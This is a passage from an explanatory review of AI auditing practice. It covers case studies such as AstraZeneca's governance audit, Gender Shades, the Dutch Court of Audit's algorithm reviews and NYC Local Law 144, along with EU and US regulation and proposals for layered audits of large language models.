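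These examples helped employees decide about particular systems, but they did not give the company a complete list of its AI systems. The auditors therefore relied on the business to help choose projects for closer review. Mökander and Floridi do not suggest that anyone hid a troublesome project, but without a full list, the auditors could not rule this out by picking systems at random.

AstraZeneca's structure caused another difficulty because each business area developed its own AI governance within the shared principles. Research staff, many of whom worked with patients or their data, tended to think of risks to patients, while commercial staff thought of financial and contractual risks. "High risk" could therefore mean different things in different departments. Mökander and Floridi suggest that auditors use a uniform procedure to check compliance with rules and adapt their more open-ended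 questions about risk to each department.

Agreeing on the principles took over six months, and spreading them through the business took another year. Even then, the auditors found that people in some parts of the company had not heard of the document explaining the principles.

Systems from outside suppliers were also hard to audit. AstraZeneca required robust and inclusive training data, and the auditors asked how teams had collected and processed theirs. But neither the company nor the auditors could fully check the data behind suppliers' systems. "We don't have access to that data," said one participant, who had tried to get it from an external partner. Mökander and Floridi warn that if a company audits only the systems it builds itself, its riskier projects may move to suppliers. They recommend adding ethical criteria to the company's existing procedures for buying software.

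They give similar advice about internal procedures. AstraZeneca already had rules for data management, quality and product safety, and employees were likely to consider an audit unnecessary if it repeated them. This supports part of the case for a combined procedure, but also suggests that a company should connect its existing checks before adding new ones.

AstraZeneca's audit had some effect before it began. Managers discussed the principles with their teams because they knew the auditors were coming, and business areas developed procedures to show that they were following the principles. One employee worried that the company was focusing too much on preparing for the audit. Mökander and Floridi saw these changes firsthand, but they had no similar unaudited company for comparison, and AstraZeneca was introducing its playbook and other measures at the same time.

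The AstraZeneca study shows that the company had begun to organise its oversight of AI, but it did not measure any effect on the behaviour of AI systems, such as whether models became fairer. The researchers also argue that auditing can save money, citing an estimate that a software fault can cost up to 15 times as much to correct during testing as during design. That estimate is for software development in general, and they report no such saving at AstraZeneca.

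### Gender Shades and its follow-up

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) did the kind of testing that AstraZeneca's auditors left out, without an invitation from any company. They examined programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (whose product was called Face++) that classified people as male or female from photographs of their faces.

Two collections of test photographs were of little use for comparing how well programs performed across skin tones, because about 80% of the people in one and 86% in the other had lighter skin. A program could do well on them while failing most darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries for their range of skin tones and their high proportions of women in parliament.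 A dermatologist provided the final skin classifications on a six-point scale, and the researchers compared the three lighter types with the three darker ones.

In April and May 2017, *Gender Shades* tested the three programs on the portraits. Their overall accuracy ranged from 87.9% to 93.7%, but it varied widely between groups. Microsoft's program made no mistakes about lighter-skinned men but misclassified the gender of about a fifth of darker-skinned women. The other two programs misclassified about a third of darker-skinned women.

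The African and European portraits differed in quality as well as in skin tone, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison within South Africa, whose parliament had consistent portraits and members with a wide range of skin tones. Error rates were again highest for darker-skinned women. On these portraits, Microsoft's program misclassified only darker-skinned women.

The researchers sent their paper to the companies in December 2017 and publicly named them in February 2018. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test on the versions available in August 2018 and added Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos.

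| Company | Lighter men, 2017 | Lighter women, 2017 | Darker men, 2017 | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | 0.8% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 7.1% | 12.0% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 22.5% |

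Within seven months of the first audit, all three companies it covered had released new versions of their systems. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Overall error rates had also fallen, so the companies had not narrowed the gap by making their systems less accurate for everyone else. The systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit did not cover, made many mistakes about darker-skinned women and none about lighter-skinned men.

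This is much better evidence of an effect than the AstraZeneca study, because the researchers ran the same test before and after. The role of the publicity is less certain. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions, which suggests it influenced them. But nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too. If the first audit had included a few companies without naming them, the researchers could have compared how quickly the two groups improved.

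Raji and Buolamwini thought that naming several competitors at once had helped, because no company would want to be the only one that failed to respond. AstraZeneca was under no such pressure, since its auditors reported to the company's own decision-makers.

The improvement was also narrow. In 2019 the US standards institute NIST tested whether 189 face recognition algorithms, most of the industry's output, could tell if two photographs showed the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African-American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. Companies could therefore correct the errors that *Gender Shades* had exposed and still sell products that were more likely to misidentify darker-skinned people.

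IBM's response created a new ethical problem. To make its training data more varied, the company built a collection of faces from photographs on Flickr, but the people who had shared them had not agreed to appear in a facial recognition dataset. An audit that covered privacy as well as fairness might have revealed this problem before IBM built the dataset.

The Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* credits the audit with shaping industry practice and policy agendas. Buolamwini founded the organisation, so this is the project's own account of its influence. Campaigners and legislators did cite the findings. But IBM left the facial recognition market in 2020, and Amazon and Microsoft limited sales to the police, after huge protests for racial equality. Nobody has worked out how much the 2018 audit contributed to these changes.

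### Nine algorithms in the Dutch government

AstraZeneca's auditors examined procedures, and Buolamwini and Gebru measured errors. The Netherlands Court of Audit, the country's national auditor, tried to address several kinds of question at once. Its *Understanding algorithms* (2021) introduced a five-part framework covering governance, the model and its data, privacy, IT controls and ethics. The court had consulted many government organisations, which until then had no common list of basic requirements.

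Brand, Hoffmann and Van der Merwe (2025) write in *Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing of AI algorithms* that the ethical questions are linked to the other four parts. They consider the framework's 2024 version very detailed but incomplete, because it covers human autonomy, fairness, the prevention of harm, and transparency but not human rights in general. They would also separate questions of bias from questions about whether a system is robust and safe.

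The Netherlands Court of Audit applied its framework to nine algorithms at nine government organisations. Three of the nine met every basic requirement, according to the court's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). The court chose systems partly for their risk and their effect on the public, so the results do not represent all government algorithms.

The failures were of several kinds. The agency responsible for identity documents could not independently verify that its algorithm judged passport photographs correctly, which could lead to discrimination. It had outsourced the system without agreeing who was responsible for what, and had not assessed the consequences for data protection. The police did not check for bias in a system that predicted where and when crime was likely. Six of the nine organisations did not know which employees had access to the algorithm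 and its data. An auditor who only compared error rates between groups would have missed the unclear responsibilities and the poor control over access.

The Netherlands Court of Audit used one framework for all nine systems, which also made the results comparable. Its *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) identifies the three systems that passed. These systems assessed drivers' medical fitness, matched traffic fines to number plates, and checked benefit payments.

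The Netherlands Court of Audit mostly found missing safeguards, not proven harm. *Algoritmes getoetst*, its full Dutch report, explains that organisations that did not look for errors could not be sure their algorithms treated everyone equally. According to a minister's written answer in the records of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the court likewise could not tell whether the police's prediction system used discriminatory criteria without examining the algorithm more deeply. The minister asked the police to improve how they recorded their checks for bias, and a police working group took up the court's recommendations.

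In a second answer, recorded by the Tweede Kamer (2022), the minister later objected that the court had judged the police by the EU's general data protection law, when a separate Dutch law governed police data. Nobody could say whether applying the Dutch law would have changed the result. The objection does not explain why the police had failed to check for bias, but it shows a drawback of using one framework everywhere, because an organisation under special rules can question the whole verdict if one part of the framework does not fit.

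The state secretary for digitisation promised to work with the organisations on the problems, but the court called the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying. It also warned that removing an algorithm can create risks. The agency that pays state pensions had stopped using one to assess applications for personal care budgets, which could leave officials with more manual work and fewer warnings of misuse.

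Later evidence does not show whether the nine systems improved. NL Times' *Government organizations use at least 120 AI systems* (2024) reports on a survey by the Netherlands Court of Audit, which found that organisations had paid little or no attention to the risks of almost half of their AI systems. They had classed 30 systems as high-risk, but the court noted that they had an incentive to avoid this label because it would bring stricter legal duties. The survey covered a different set of systems, so it can't measure the effect of the 2022 audit, but it shows that checking for risks had not become routine across the government two years later.

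According to a newspaper report, the police have quietly stopped using the prediction system that failed the audit. In March 2026, the justice minister answered a member of parliament's questions about the report (van Weel, 2026, *Vragen van het lid El Abassi (DENK)*). The decision may be a late effect of the audit, but the police could also have abandoned the system for other reasons, such as its cost or poor predictions.

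Warnings about an algorithm can have little effect, as a Dutch probation case shows. In 2020 researchers told the justice ministry that OxRec, an algorithm used in probation, could indirectly lead to ethnic profiling because it used postcodes. DutchNews.nl (2026) quotes an official who said the department took this "very seriously" but believed there was enough scientific evidence to treat neighbourhood and income as relevant. By February 2026 errors in probation algorithms had come to light. The official could not rule out that some people had left prison too early or received longer sentences, though she thought it very unlikely. These errors may have had nothing to do with postcodes, but the researchers' concern that postcodes could act as a proxy for ethnicity was plausible, and the department was free to decide for itself that it was not serious enough.

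### Two pilots with recommendations but no results

Benbouzid and colleagues piloted their combined procedure on two systems, both from members of a consortium that the project belonged to. Neither pilot covered every stage of a system's life.

The first system helped engineers set up a safety component whose motor had to work in all conditions, including in extreme temperatures and on slopes. It suggested several sets of parameters, ranked by expected performance, and an engineer chose one. The auditors worked with the product owner, the lead developer and the lead user interface designer. The system was almost ready for sale, and some of the data and models from its development were no longer accessible.

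The auditors noticed that the screen did not show engineers how uncertain the suggestions were or make clear that they still had to use their own judgement, so an engineer might simply accept the first suggestion. They proposed recording the engineers' choices so that someone could check them later, and running an experiment in which the program would sometimes shuffle its list. If engineers kept choosing the top suggestion even when a better one was lower down, they were relying too much on the ranking. Reviewing documents or testing the model alone would not have measured this reliance.

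The second system was the vision software of GARMI, a robot that helps elderly people. During rehabilitation exercises, the software monitors the patient's face and stops the exercise if it detects pain. The robot was still a research project. Its developers had worked with ethicists but had not yet produced enough records about the data and models for a full audit. The auditors told them which documents to create and asked them to show that their handling of facial and body data complied with privacy law.

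The auditors postponed most of their questions about fairness until the developers had more evidence. This was understandable at an early stage, but the questions matter for this robot. *Gender Shades* had shown that software can read some groups' faces much less accurately than others'. If GARMI missed signs of pain in darker-skinned patients, it might continue an exercise that was hurting them.

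Benbouzid and colleagues concluded that auditors should start early, because missing records are expensive to reconstruct. Their two pilots support this, since the first audit came too late for the auditors to recover everything, while the second came early enough for them to tell the developers what to keep. They also write that late audits significantly increase the cost of compliance, but give no figures. The pilots' recommendations were sensible, but their effects are unknown, because Benbouzid and colleagues do not report whether the engineers ever ran the shuffling experiment or whether GARMI's developers wrote the missing documents.

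### Do audits protect people or only reassure them?

Critics call a weak or narrow audit "audit-washing" when it makes a system or company look more trustworthy than it is. Power had already identified reassurance as the main product of financial auditing, and AI companies have an obvious incentive to buy it. A company can truthfully announce that an independent firm audited its AI even if the firm never tested a model.

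Although Raji and Buolamwini had shown with *Actionable Auditing* that companies can respond quickly to an audit, they and Costanza-Chock argued in 2022 that voluntary audits without agreed standards could not be relied on to hold companies to account. They wanted the law to require independent audits and the disclosure of key findings. They also wanted auditors to consider reports of real harm and involve the people most likely to suffer it.

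The AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York, went further in 2023, warning that a policy built around audits could strengthen the technology industry, which has the money and expertise to shape them, and leave much of the burden of proving harm to people with few resources. It also feared that technical audits would distract from the question of whether companies should build certain systems at all. *Gender Shades* is open to part of this criticism, since a program that classifies everyone's face equally well may still be used for unwelcome surveillance. However, the audit did not prevent the larger debate in this case, since legislators who wanted to restrict such surveillance also used its findings.

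Birhane and colleagues studied audits by academics, journalists, regulators, campaigners, law firms and consultants, and found in 2024 that only some led to the accountability the auditors sought. The Dutch experience fits this finding. There, one public report led a state secretary to promise action, but the police responded to it in a way that worried the auditors.

Defenders of auditing reply that even an immature practice has benefits. Benbouzid and colleagues argue that internal audits give developers a reason to document their data, models and risks. Mökander and Floridi add that auditing a company's procedures helps it improve how it builds its next systems, instead of only assigning blame for the last one. AstraZeneca's experience supports the more modest part of this reply, since managers discussed the principles and departments assigned new responsibilities because an audit was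 coming.

A record protects an applicant only if someone later uses it. Nobody has studied AstraZeneca's new procedures for long enough to report whether they stopped or changed a harmful system. Auditors cannot easily tell from their own experience either, because many of those Schiff and colleagues interviewed had no specific way to judge whether an audit had succeeded.

The critics also lack measurements, so researchers do not know how common audit-washing is or how many people it misleads. None of these studies asked patients, applicants or citizens whether an audit had made them trust a system more than they should. At AstraZeneca the audience was inside the company, so the audit may have reassured hardly anyone else. It is still reasonable to suspect audit-washing when a company advertises a favourable report but keeps the audit's scope secret.

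Among these cases, only *Actionable Auditing* measured a change in what the audited systems did. Mökander and Floridi recorded how many hours an audit took and saw employees prepare for it. The Dutch court counted missing safeguards. Claims that audits save money, earn justified public trust or prevent harm still rest mainly on argument. Much of the newer work proposes more procedures, as Brand and colleagues do for national audit offices, instead of following up old audits.

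The cases that researchers can study may also be unusual, because AstraZeneca and the consortium members gave them access, and a company that expected embarrassing findings might have refused. Published accounts could therefore make voluntary audits look better than they are. They could also omit some successes, because a company that finds and quietly corrects an unfair model has little reason to tell anyone.

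A follow-up can take little work if the auditor tested the system directly. Raji and Buolamwini mainly had to run the same portraits through newer programs. An auditor of the hiring model could keep a set of test applications, with and without career gaps, and score them again six months after the company received the report. If carers still lost the same number of points, the company would struggle to call the audit a success, even if its staff had written many documents in response.

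## Have legal audit requirements joined the pieces together?

A law can require an audit of a company that would never have volunteered for one. It can also specify what the auditor must examine, so lawmakers could require several connected checks instead of a single test. New York City and the European Union have made very different choices about what an audit must cover.

### New York City's Local Law 144

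In July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) explains that the law applies to employers in the city that use machine learning to score, classify or rank people for hiring or promotion, but only if the software "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. The city's rules define this as relying on the software's output alone, giving it more weight than any other factor, or using it to overrule other conclusions.

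The hiring company's recruiters interview the applicants with the highest scores, so the law would apply if the jobs were in New York. But if the company told recruiters to give the score no more weight than a cover letter, the law would not cover the same model.

An employer that uses a tool covered by the law must have an independent auditor test it every year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The auditor compares the sexes, racial and ethnic groups, and combinations of the two, such as Black women and white men, and reports the share of each group that the tool selected or, if the tool scores people, the share that scored above the median. The auditor uses these rates to calculate the impact ratio.

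This is a single kind of measurement, and it may not match how the employer uses the tool. Suppose the hiring model scores 500 applicants from each of two groups, and 250 people in each group score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If recruiters interview only the 100 highest scorers, and 75 come from one group, the other group gets a third as many interviews. The company could publish the impact ratio without mentioning the gap in interviews.

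The law also does not require auditors to check for bias related to disability, age or religion (Groves and colleagues, 2024, *Auditing Work*). It sets no minimum impact ratio, and an employer whose audit reveals a large difference does not have to correct the tool or stop using it. The hiring company could publish its ratio of 0.69 and keep using the tool unchanged, although rejected applicants might sue under other discrimination laws. Nobody would have to ask how the company decided who was qualified, whether postcodes acted as a proxy, or whether carers got lower scores.

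Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules do not specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. Access is a particular problem because the rules place the duties on employers, most of whom rent their software. According to Wright and colleagues, neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the vendor's training data or the inner workings of its model.

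### Looking for the audits

Wright and colleagues checked whether employers were obeying the law by having 155 Cornell University students act as job seekers in October and November 2023. The students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The sample came mostly from companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so it may not represent employers of less credentialed workers.

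The students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had published an audit.

These numbers do not show how many employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit might not use such software, might have decided that its software did not count, or might have hidden the report where a student could not find it in half an hour. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether an employer without a report is violating the law or exempt from it. When the researchers contacted employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used hiring algorithms elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City.

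Of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports, only nine were below 0.80. This may be because the tools were fair, but employers also had a reason not to publish bad results. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. A lawyer might therefore advise a client to risk the fine instead of publishing evidence that applicants could use in court. One employer had removed a report with ratios below 0.80 before the study began, though the researchers could not establish why.

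Interviews by Groves and colleagues support the idea that clients publish audits selectively. The researchers sent 42 invitations and, between July and December 2023, interviewed 16 experts and practitioners. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Auditors also said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule. This evidence is testimony rather than measurement, and some of the researchers had taken part in the public consultation on the law, but the auditors had seen results that the students could not.

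Groves and colleagues concluded that the law had not created an effective auditing regime. They found that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a hiring tool so much that most companies considered their tools exempt. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors, and disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The law made audits compulsory but did not resolve the problems of access and independence that already limited voluntary audits.

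### What the published audits contain

In a larger study, *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find from the law's first 16 months. The city kept no public register, so the team, which included two employees of the American Civil Liberties Union, spent hundreds of hours searching. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool used for one type of job.

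In 53% of these audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.80. This conflicts less with the earlier study than it seems to, because a single report can contain dozens of ratios. Half of all reports could include a low one even if nearly all ratios were above 0.80.

Missing data made the ratios hard to trust. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and sometimes these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If x applicants have no recorded group, and all of them might belong to the group under examination, its true selection rate lies between two limits:

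selected / (applied + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applied + x)

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to the hiring company, and the model selects 50 men and 45 women. The impact ratio for women is 0.90. Now suppose another 50 applicants did not state their sex, and all were women. If the model rejected all 50, women's selection rate would be 30% (45 of 150) and the impact ratio would be 0.60. If it selected all 50, the ratio would be 1.27.

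With this method, 70% of the reported ratios could actually have been below 0.80. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants were split among the groups in the same proportions as the other applicants, the figure fell to 28%. This still means the audits could not rule out discrimination, but it does not show that the tools discriminated.

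Some audits contained no information about real applicants. The law lets auditors use test data if there is too little historical data, and 16% of the reports did so. In at least one case, the scores came from a random number generator, so they could not be used to measure how the tool treated people. The law also lets employers that use the same tool pool their data, so an employer could publish an audit that included few or none of its own applicants, even if its passing score differed from the other employers'.

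Gerchick and colleagues argue that an audit of one hiring tool in isolation is incomplete. Applicants may encounter several programs and people before they get a job offer. At the hiring company, a fair scoring model would do little to help carers if another program had already removed applications with long career gaps. Local Law 144 could require a separate audit of each program, but it does not require anyone to examine their combined effect.

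### Enforcement in New York

In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published a review of how New York City was enforcing Local Law 144. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's team found 17 possible violations among 32 companies where the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found only one problem. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's compliance reviews.

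The department relied on complaints, and applicants who don't know that software scored them are unlikely to complain. A lack of skill or care was also part of the problem, since the Comptroller's team found many more problems at the same companies. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to adopt most of the recommendations. They expect stricter enforcement, but they work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and benefits when employers expect it too.

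### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires much more than one ratio. It classes most software for recruiting and selecting people as high-risk. The provider (the company that develops such a system or has it developed) must manage risks throughout the system's life, examine the training data for bias, test the system's accuracy and robustness, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible.

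Providers also need a quality management system, a set of written procedures for design, testing, data management, monitoring after launch and reporting serious incidents. The procedures must specify who is responsible for what. This system resembles the one that a company can certify under ISO/IEC 42001, but the Act ties it to legal requirements for particular AI systems. In principle, it links many of the activities that Mökander and colleagues found being done in isolation in 2021.

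Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment before selling or using it. A provider of hiring software may do the assessment itself. It confirms that its quality management system meets the requirements, examines the technical documentation, and checks that the design process and the plan for later monitoring match that documentation. The provider then signs a declaration that the system complies with the Act. If it substantially changes the system, it must repeat the assessment. The capAI procedure was an early attempt to help companies with these assessments.

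The hiring company could therefore assess the scoring model itself if it had developed it. The Act does not require the employees who assess the system to be independent of those who built it, so the assessment may not be an audit under the 2021 definition. Regulators can ask for the documents later, but no outsider has to check them before the company starts scoring applicants. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) calls the Act's obligations for high-risk systems "predominantly self-regulatory".

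Some systems do need an outside assessor, known as a notified body. These include certain biometric systems whose providers have not fully applied the EU's official technical standards, and some products, such as medical devices, that already need outside approval. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act and clarified that a product does not need a notified body just because it contains high-risk AI. Manufacturers can still rely on official standards instead if the rules for that type of product allow it.

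#### The postponed timetable

The main duties for hiring software were due to apply from August 2026, but the amendments postponed them. These came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reports that negotiators agreed to apply the duties from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as employment, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. In December 2026, the hiring company therefore has another year to complete a conformity assessment.

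The European Union attributed the delay to late technical standards and late national arrangements for conformity assessment. The Act sets broad requirements, such as an appropriate level of accuracy, and relies on standards organisations to turn them into detailed criteria that providers can test their systems against. Legislators had required companies to assess their systems before these criteria were finished.

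The amendments also reduced some duties. All small and medium-sized companies may now use a simplified quality management system, which only the very smallest could use before. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) explains that most of the high-risk requirements for machinery will move from the AI Act into the EU's machinery rules by August 2028. This could keep manufacturers from doing the same work twice, but auditors will find AI requirements in different laws.

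One amendment eases the conflict between fairness and privacy. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias if this was strictly necessary and they followed strict safeguards. This amendment extended the permission to companies that use these systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems. If the hiring company bought its model from a supplier, it could now have a legal basis for using health data to check whether disabled applicants get lower scores. It would still have to show that the check could not work without this data.

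The EU has also partly avoided New York's problem of null compliance. A provider may decide that a system in one of the listed areas is not high-risk because it does only a minor task and poses no significant risk. But the provider must document this decision and register the system in an EU database, and the authorities can ask to see the reasoning. In New York, an employer that decides its tool is exempt does not have to tell anyone. The EU exemption would not help the hiring company, because the Act treats every system in these areas that profiles people as high-risk.

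### Independent audits of large platforms

The Digital Services Act, a separate EU law, has stricter rules about who does the auditing. Online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. Each company first assesses the risks its service creates, for example to elections, children or freedom of expression, and takes steps to reduce them. The auditor then judges whether the company has met these and its other duties under the law.

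This is closer to a connected examination than anything in Local Law 144. An auditor of a social network might look at how the company tested its recommendation algorithm, who reviewed the results and what changed afterwards. If the overall opinion is not fully positive, the auditor recommends improvements, and the company has one month to report how it will carry them out or why it will not. The company must also publish the audit report, although it can remove confidential information.

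Employers in New York do not have to publish a response, which would give outsiders something to check a year later. But the company chooses and pays the auditor and, as Terzis and colleagues pointed out, also proposes the benchmarks. It could meet an undemanding benchmark for reducing harm to teenagers while its algorithm continued to recommend harmful videos to them.

The first reports came out in late 2024, but they are poor evidence of whether the audits have made platforms safer, because they give an auditor's opinion on whether a company assessed its risks diligently and don't measure what users later saw. To show an effect, someone would have to run the same test on a platform before and after its audit, as Raji and Buolamwini did with facial analysis software.

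The amendments to the AI Act connect it to the Digital Services Act. When a large platform contains an AI system, the platform's risk assessment, safeguards and independent audit are the starting point for assessing that system. Officials who enforce the Digital Services Act may also ask for the opinion of the AI Office, the EU body that supervises some AI systems. This could prevent a second team from investigating the same algorithm without seeing the first team's findings. However, officials need the company's consent to use information obtained under one law to enforce the other, so a company could stop them from combining evidence even when it reveals a violation.

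### Who should evaluate the evaluators?

The main bills on advanced AI in the US Congress concern the most capable models, not hiring software, but they also have to address who is fit to do an audit. None had become law by 4 December 2026.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, circulated a confidential draft bill in Congress, and it became public in October. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), evaluators would have to register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence, and could certify themselves. The AI company could pay their fees, provided the fees did not depend on the findings. Evaluators who discovered an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

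Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, objected that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Banning payment by result would not prevent this, because an evaluator known for strictness could stop getting work. Licensing could help if the licensing body had clear standards and withdrew licences from lax evaluators. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part of the draft that would override some state laws, including rules on third-party evaluation.

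*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three other proposals. The FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act would both rely on independent verification organisations. MONITOR would also require a company to get a licence for each model before releasing it. The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them.

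Government evaluators would not depend on the company for income, and those who worked inside it could probably see more than an outside firm. But they might grow too close to the people they work beside, and the government would have to recruit enough experts. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law. The White House is moving faster and has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, so companies may choose their auditors before Congress has decided what makes one independent.

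### Common standards or narrower audits?

Supporters of legal requirements can argue that such requirements give auditors the common standards they lacked. Local Law 144 gave auditors of hiring tools one formula and a list of groups. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) takes audit criteria from the law, so practitioners can build a procedure on a legal requirement.

But the law did not fully standardise even this one calculation. If auditors divide every group's rate by the highest rate, no impact ratio can exceed 1. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio above 1 in 54% of the audits, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. Audits from different years were also hard to compare. The researchers could find a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some of the follow-ups seemed to use data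 from the same period as the earlier report.

There is also direct evidence that the law narrowed what auditors delivered. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes how the audit firm Eticas.ai adapted its broader method for detecting bias to fit Local Law 144. Gerchick and colleagues found that nearly every audit reported results only for the groups the law listed. An employer that pays for this audit gets a document it can publish and has little legal reason to also pay for a check on age or disability.

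Without the law, many of these employers might have had no audit at all, let alone a broader one. The law requires employers to publish only a summary, so some auditors may also have done further tests for their clients in private. None of these studies compares the audits that employers bought before and after 2023, so the evidence of narrowing is stronger for the published summaries than for the audits themselves.

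A narrow audit can still mislead people who mistake it for a broad one. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". Another audit relied entirely on test data and marked every result in green. Vendors could exaggerate the results of a voluntary audit in the same way, but a legal requirement makes the claim sound more official.

The EU took the opposite risk. Its requirements are broad, but companies do much of the assessment themselves. If the hiring company sold its model in Europe, it would have to examine its training data, and a conscientious employee might discover that the label "qualified" meant similar to past employees whom managers had liked. In New York, an independent auditor would publish an impact ratio but would not need to examine the label. Neither law requires an independent auditor to check both the label and the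 impact ratio before the company starts using the model.

Mökander takes a lesson from safety engineering that no audit is stronger than the institutions behind it. New York's experience supports this, since even a simple requirement achieved little when employers could exempt themselves and the city missed most of the apparent violations. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central register of audits, a standard format, and checks on more groups, which would make audits easier to compare and embarrassing ones harder to remove. However, an auditor would also need access to the vendor's model and the employer's records to learn why a group got lower scores, and Local Law 144 doesn't guarantee access to either.

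## Can the same methods audit general-purpose AI models?

An auditor who needs both the vendor's model and the employer's records has a harder job when a third company trained the model. Suppose the hiring company replaces its scoring model with a vendor's tool that sends each application to a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. The language model summarises the application and recommends whether to interview the applicant. The language model's developer also sells access to thousands of other businesses, which use the same model to write code, translate contracts or answer patients' questions.

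This disrupts several steps of an ordinary audit. The eight-step procedure begins with the system's purpose, but this model has no single purpose. An auditor at the developer therefore can't list the people it will affect, let alone say how it will affect them.

The model's behaviour also depends on the prompt, the text it receives. It may leave out an applicant's four-year career gap if the vendor prompts it to summarise the applicant's skills, but list the gap first if prompted for any concerns. Testing one wording therefore reveals little about how the model behaves with the other, and the vendor can change the wording quickly.

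Because many firms build products on the same model, a flaw in it can spread to all those products. If the flaw causes a hiring tool to deny carers interviews, the model's developer, the tool's vendor and the employer can blame one another.

### Three layers of audit

In *Auditing large language models* (2023), Mökander, Schuett and colleagues argued that existing technology-oriented audits don't fit general-purpose models. A functionality audit needs a specific purpose to examine, and an impact audit needs a specific system with observable effects. They proposed separate audits of the developer, the model and each product built on it, with each auditor using the others' findings.

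| Layer | What the auditor examines | Access needed | What the auditor passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance audit | The developer's procedures, records and division of responsibility | Staff, documents, training data and methods | Intended and forbidden uses of the model |
| Model audit | The model's abilities and weaknesses before release | The model and its training data | Known limitations |
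| Application audit | One product's purpose, and its effects before and after launch | Inputs, outputs and public information | Records of the product's effects |

In the hiring example, the governance auditor might confirm that the developer allows its model in recruitment tools only if a person makes the hiring decision. The model auditor might find that the model sometimes invents details when it summarises long documents. The application auditor would then know to check whether recruiters make the decisions themselves and whether summaries of long applications are accurate.

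The application auditor could also submit matched applications with and without a career gap. If the tool recommended carers less often, the developer would receive this result and could retrain the model or warn other customers. The next governance auditor would check whether the developer had a procedure for handling such reports. Sending results back to the developer helps meet one of the 2021 paper's seven criteria, that findings should lead to redesign.

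Mökander and colleagues suggest that model auditors examine at least performance, robustness, information security and truthfulness. They leave most questions of discrimination to application audits, because what counts as unjust depends on the setting and the country. This is sensible, but they also want governance and model audits to be obligatory for developers and application audits to be "employed more selectively". Application audits are therefore the most likely to be missing, even though they are the best suited to discovering the penalty for carers.

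They also decided against governance audits of the firms that build products, because there are too many such firms, so the vendor might never have to explain who approves its prompts.

It is also hard to measure properties such as truthfulness. TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions in 38 subject areas, gives a model a percentage score, but Mökander and colleagues warn that a high score does not show that the model will be truthful in a specialised field. A high-scoring model could still falsely report that a job applicant had been dismissed from a previous job.

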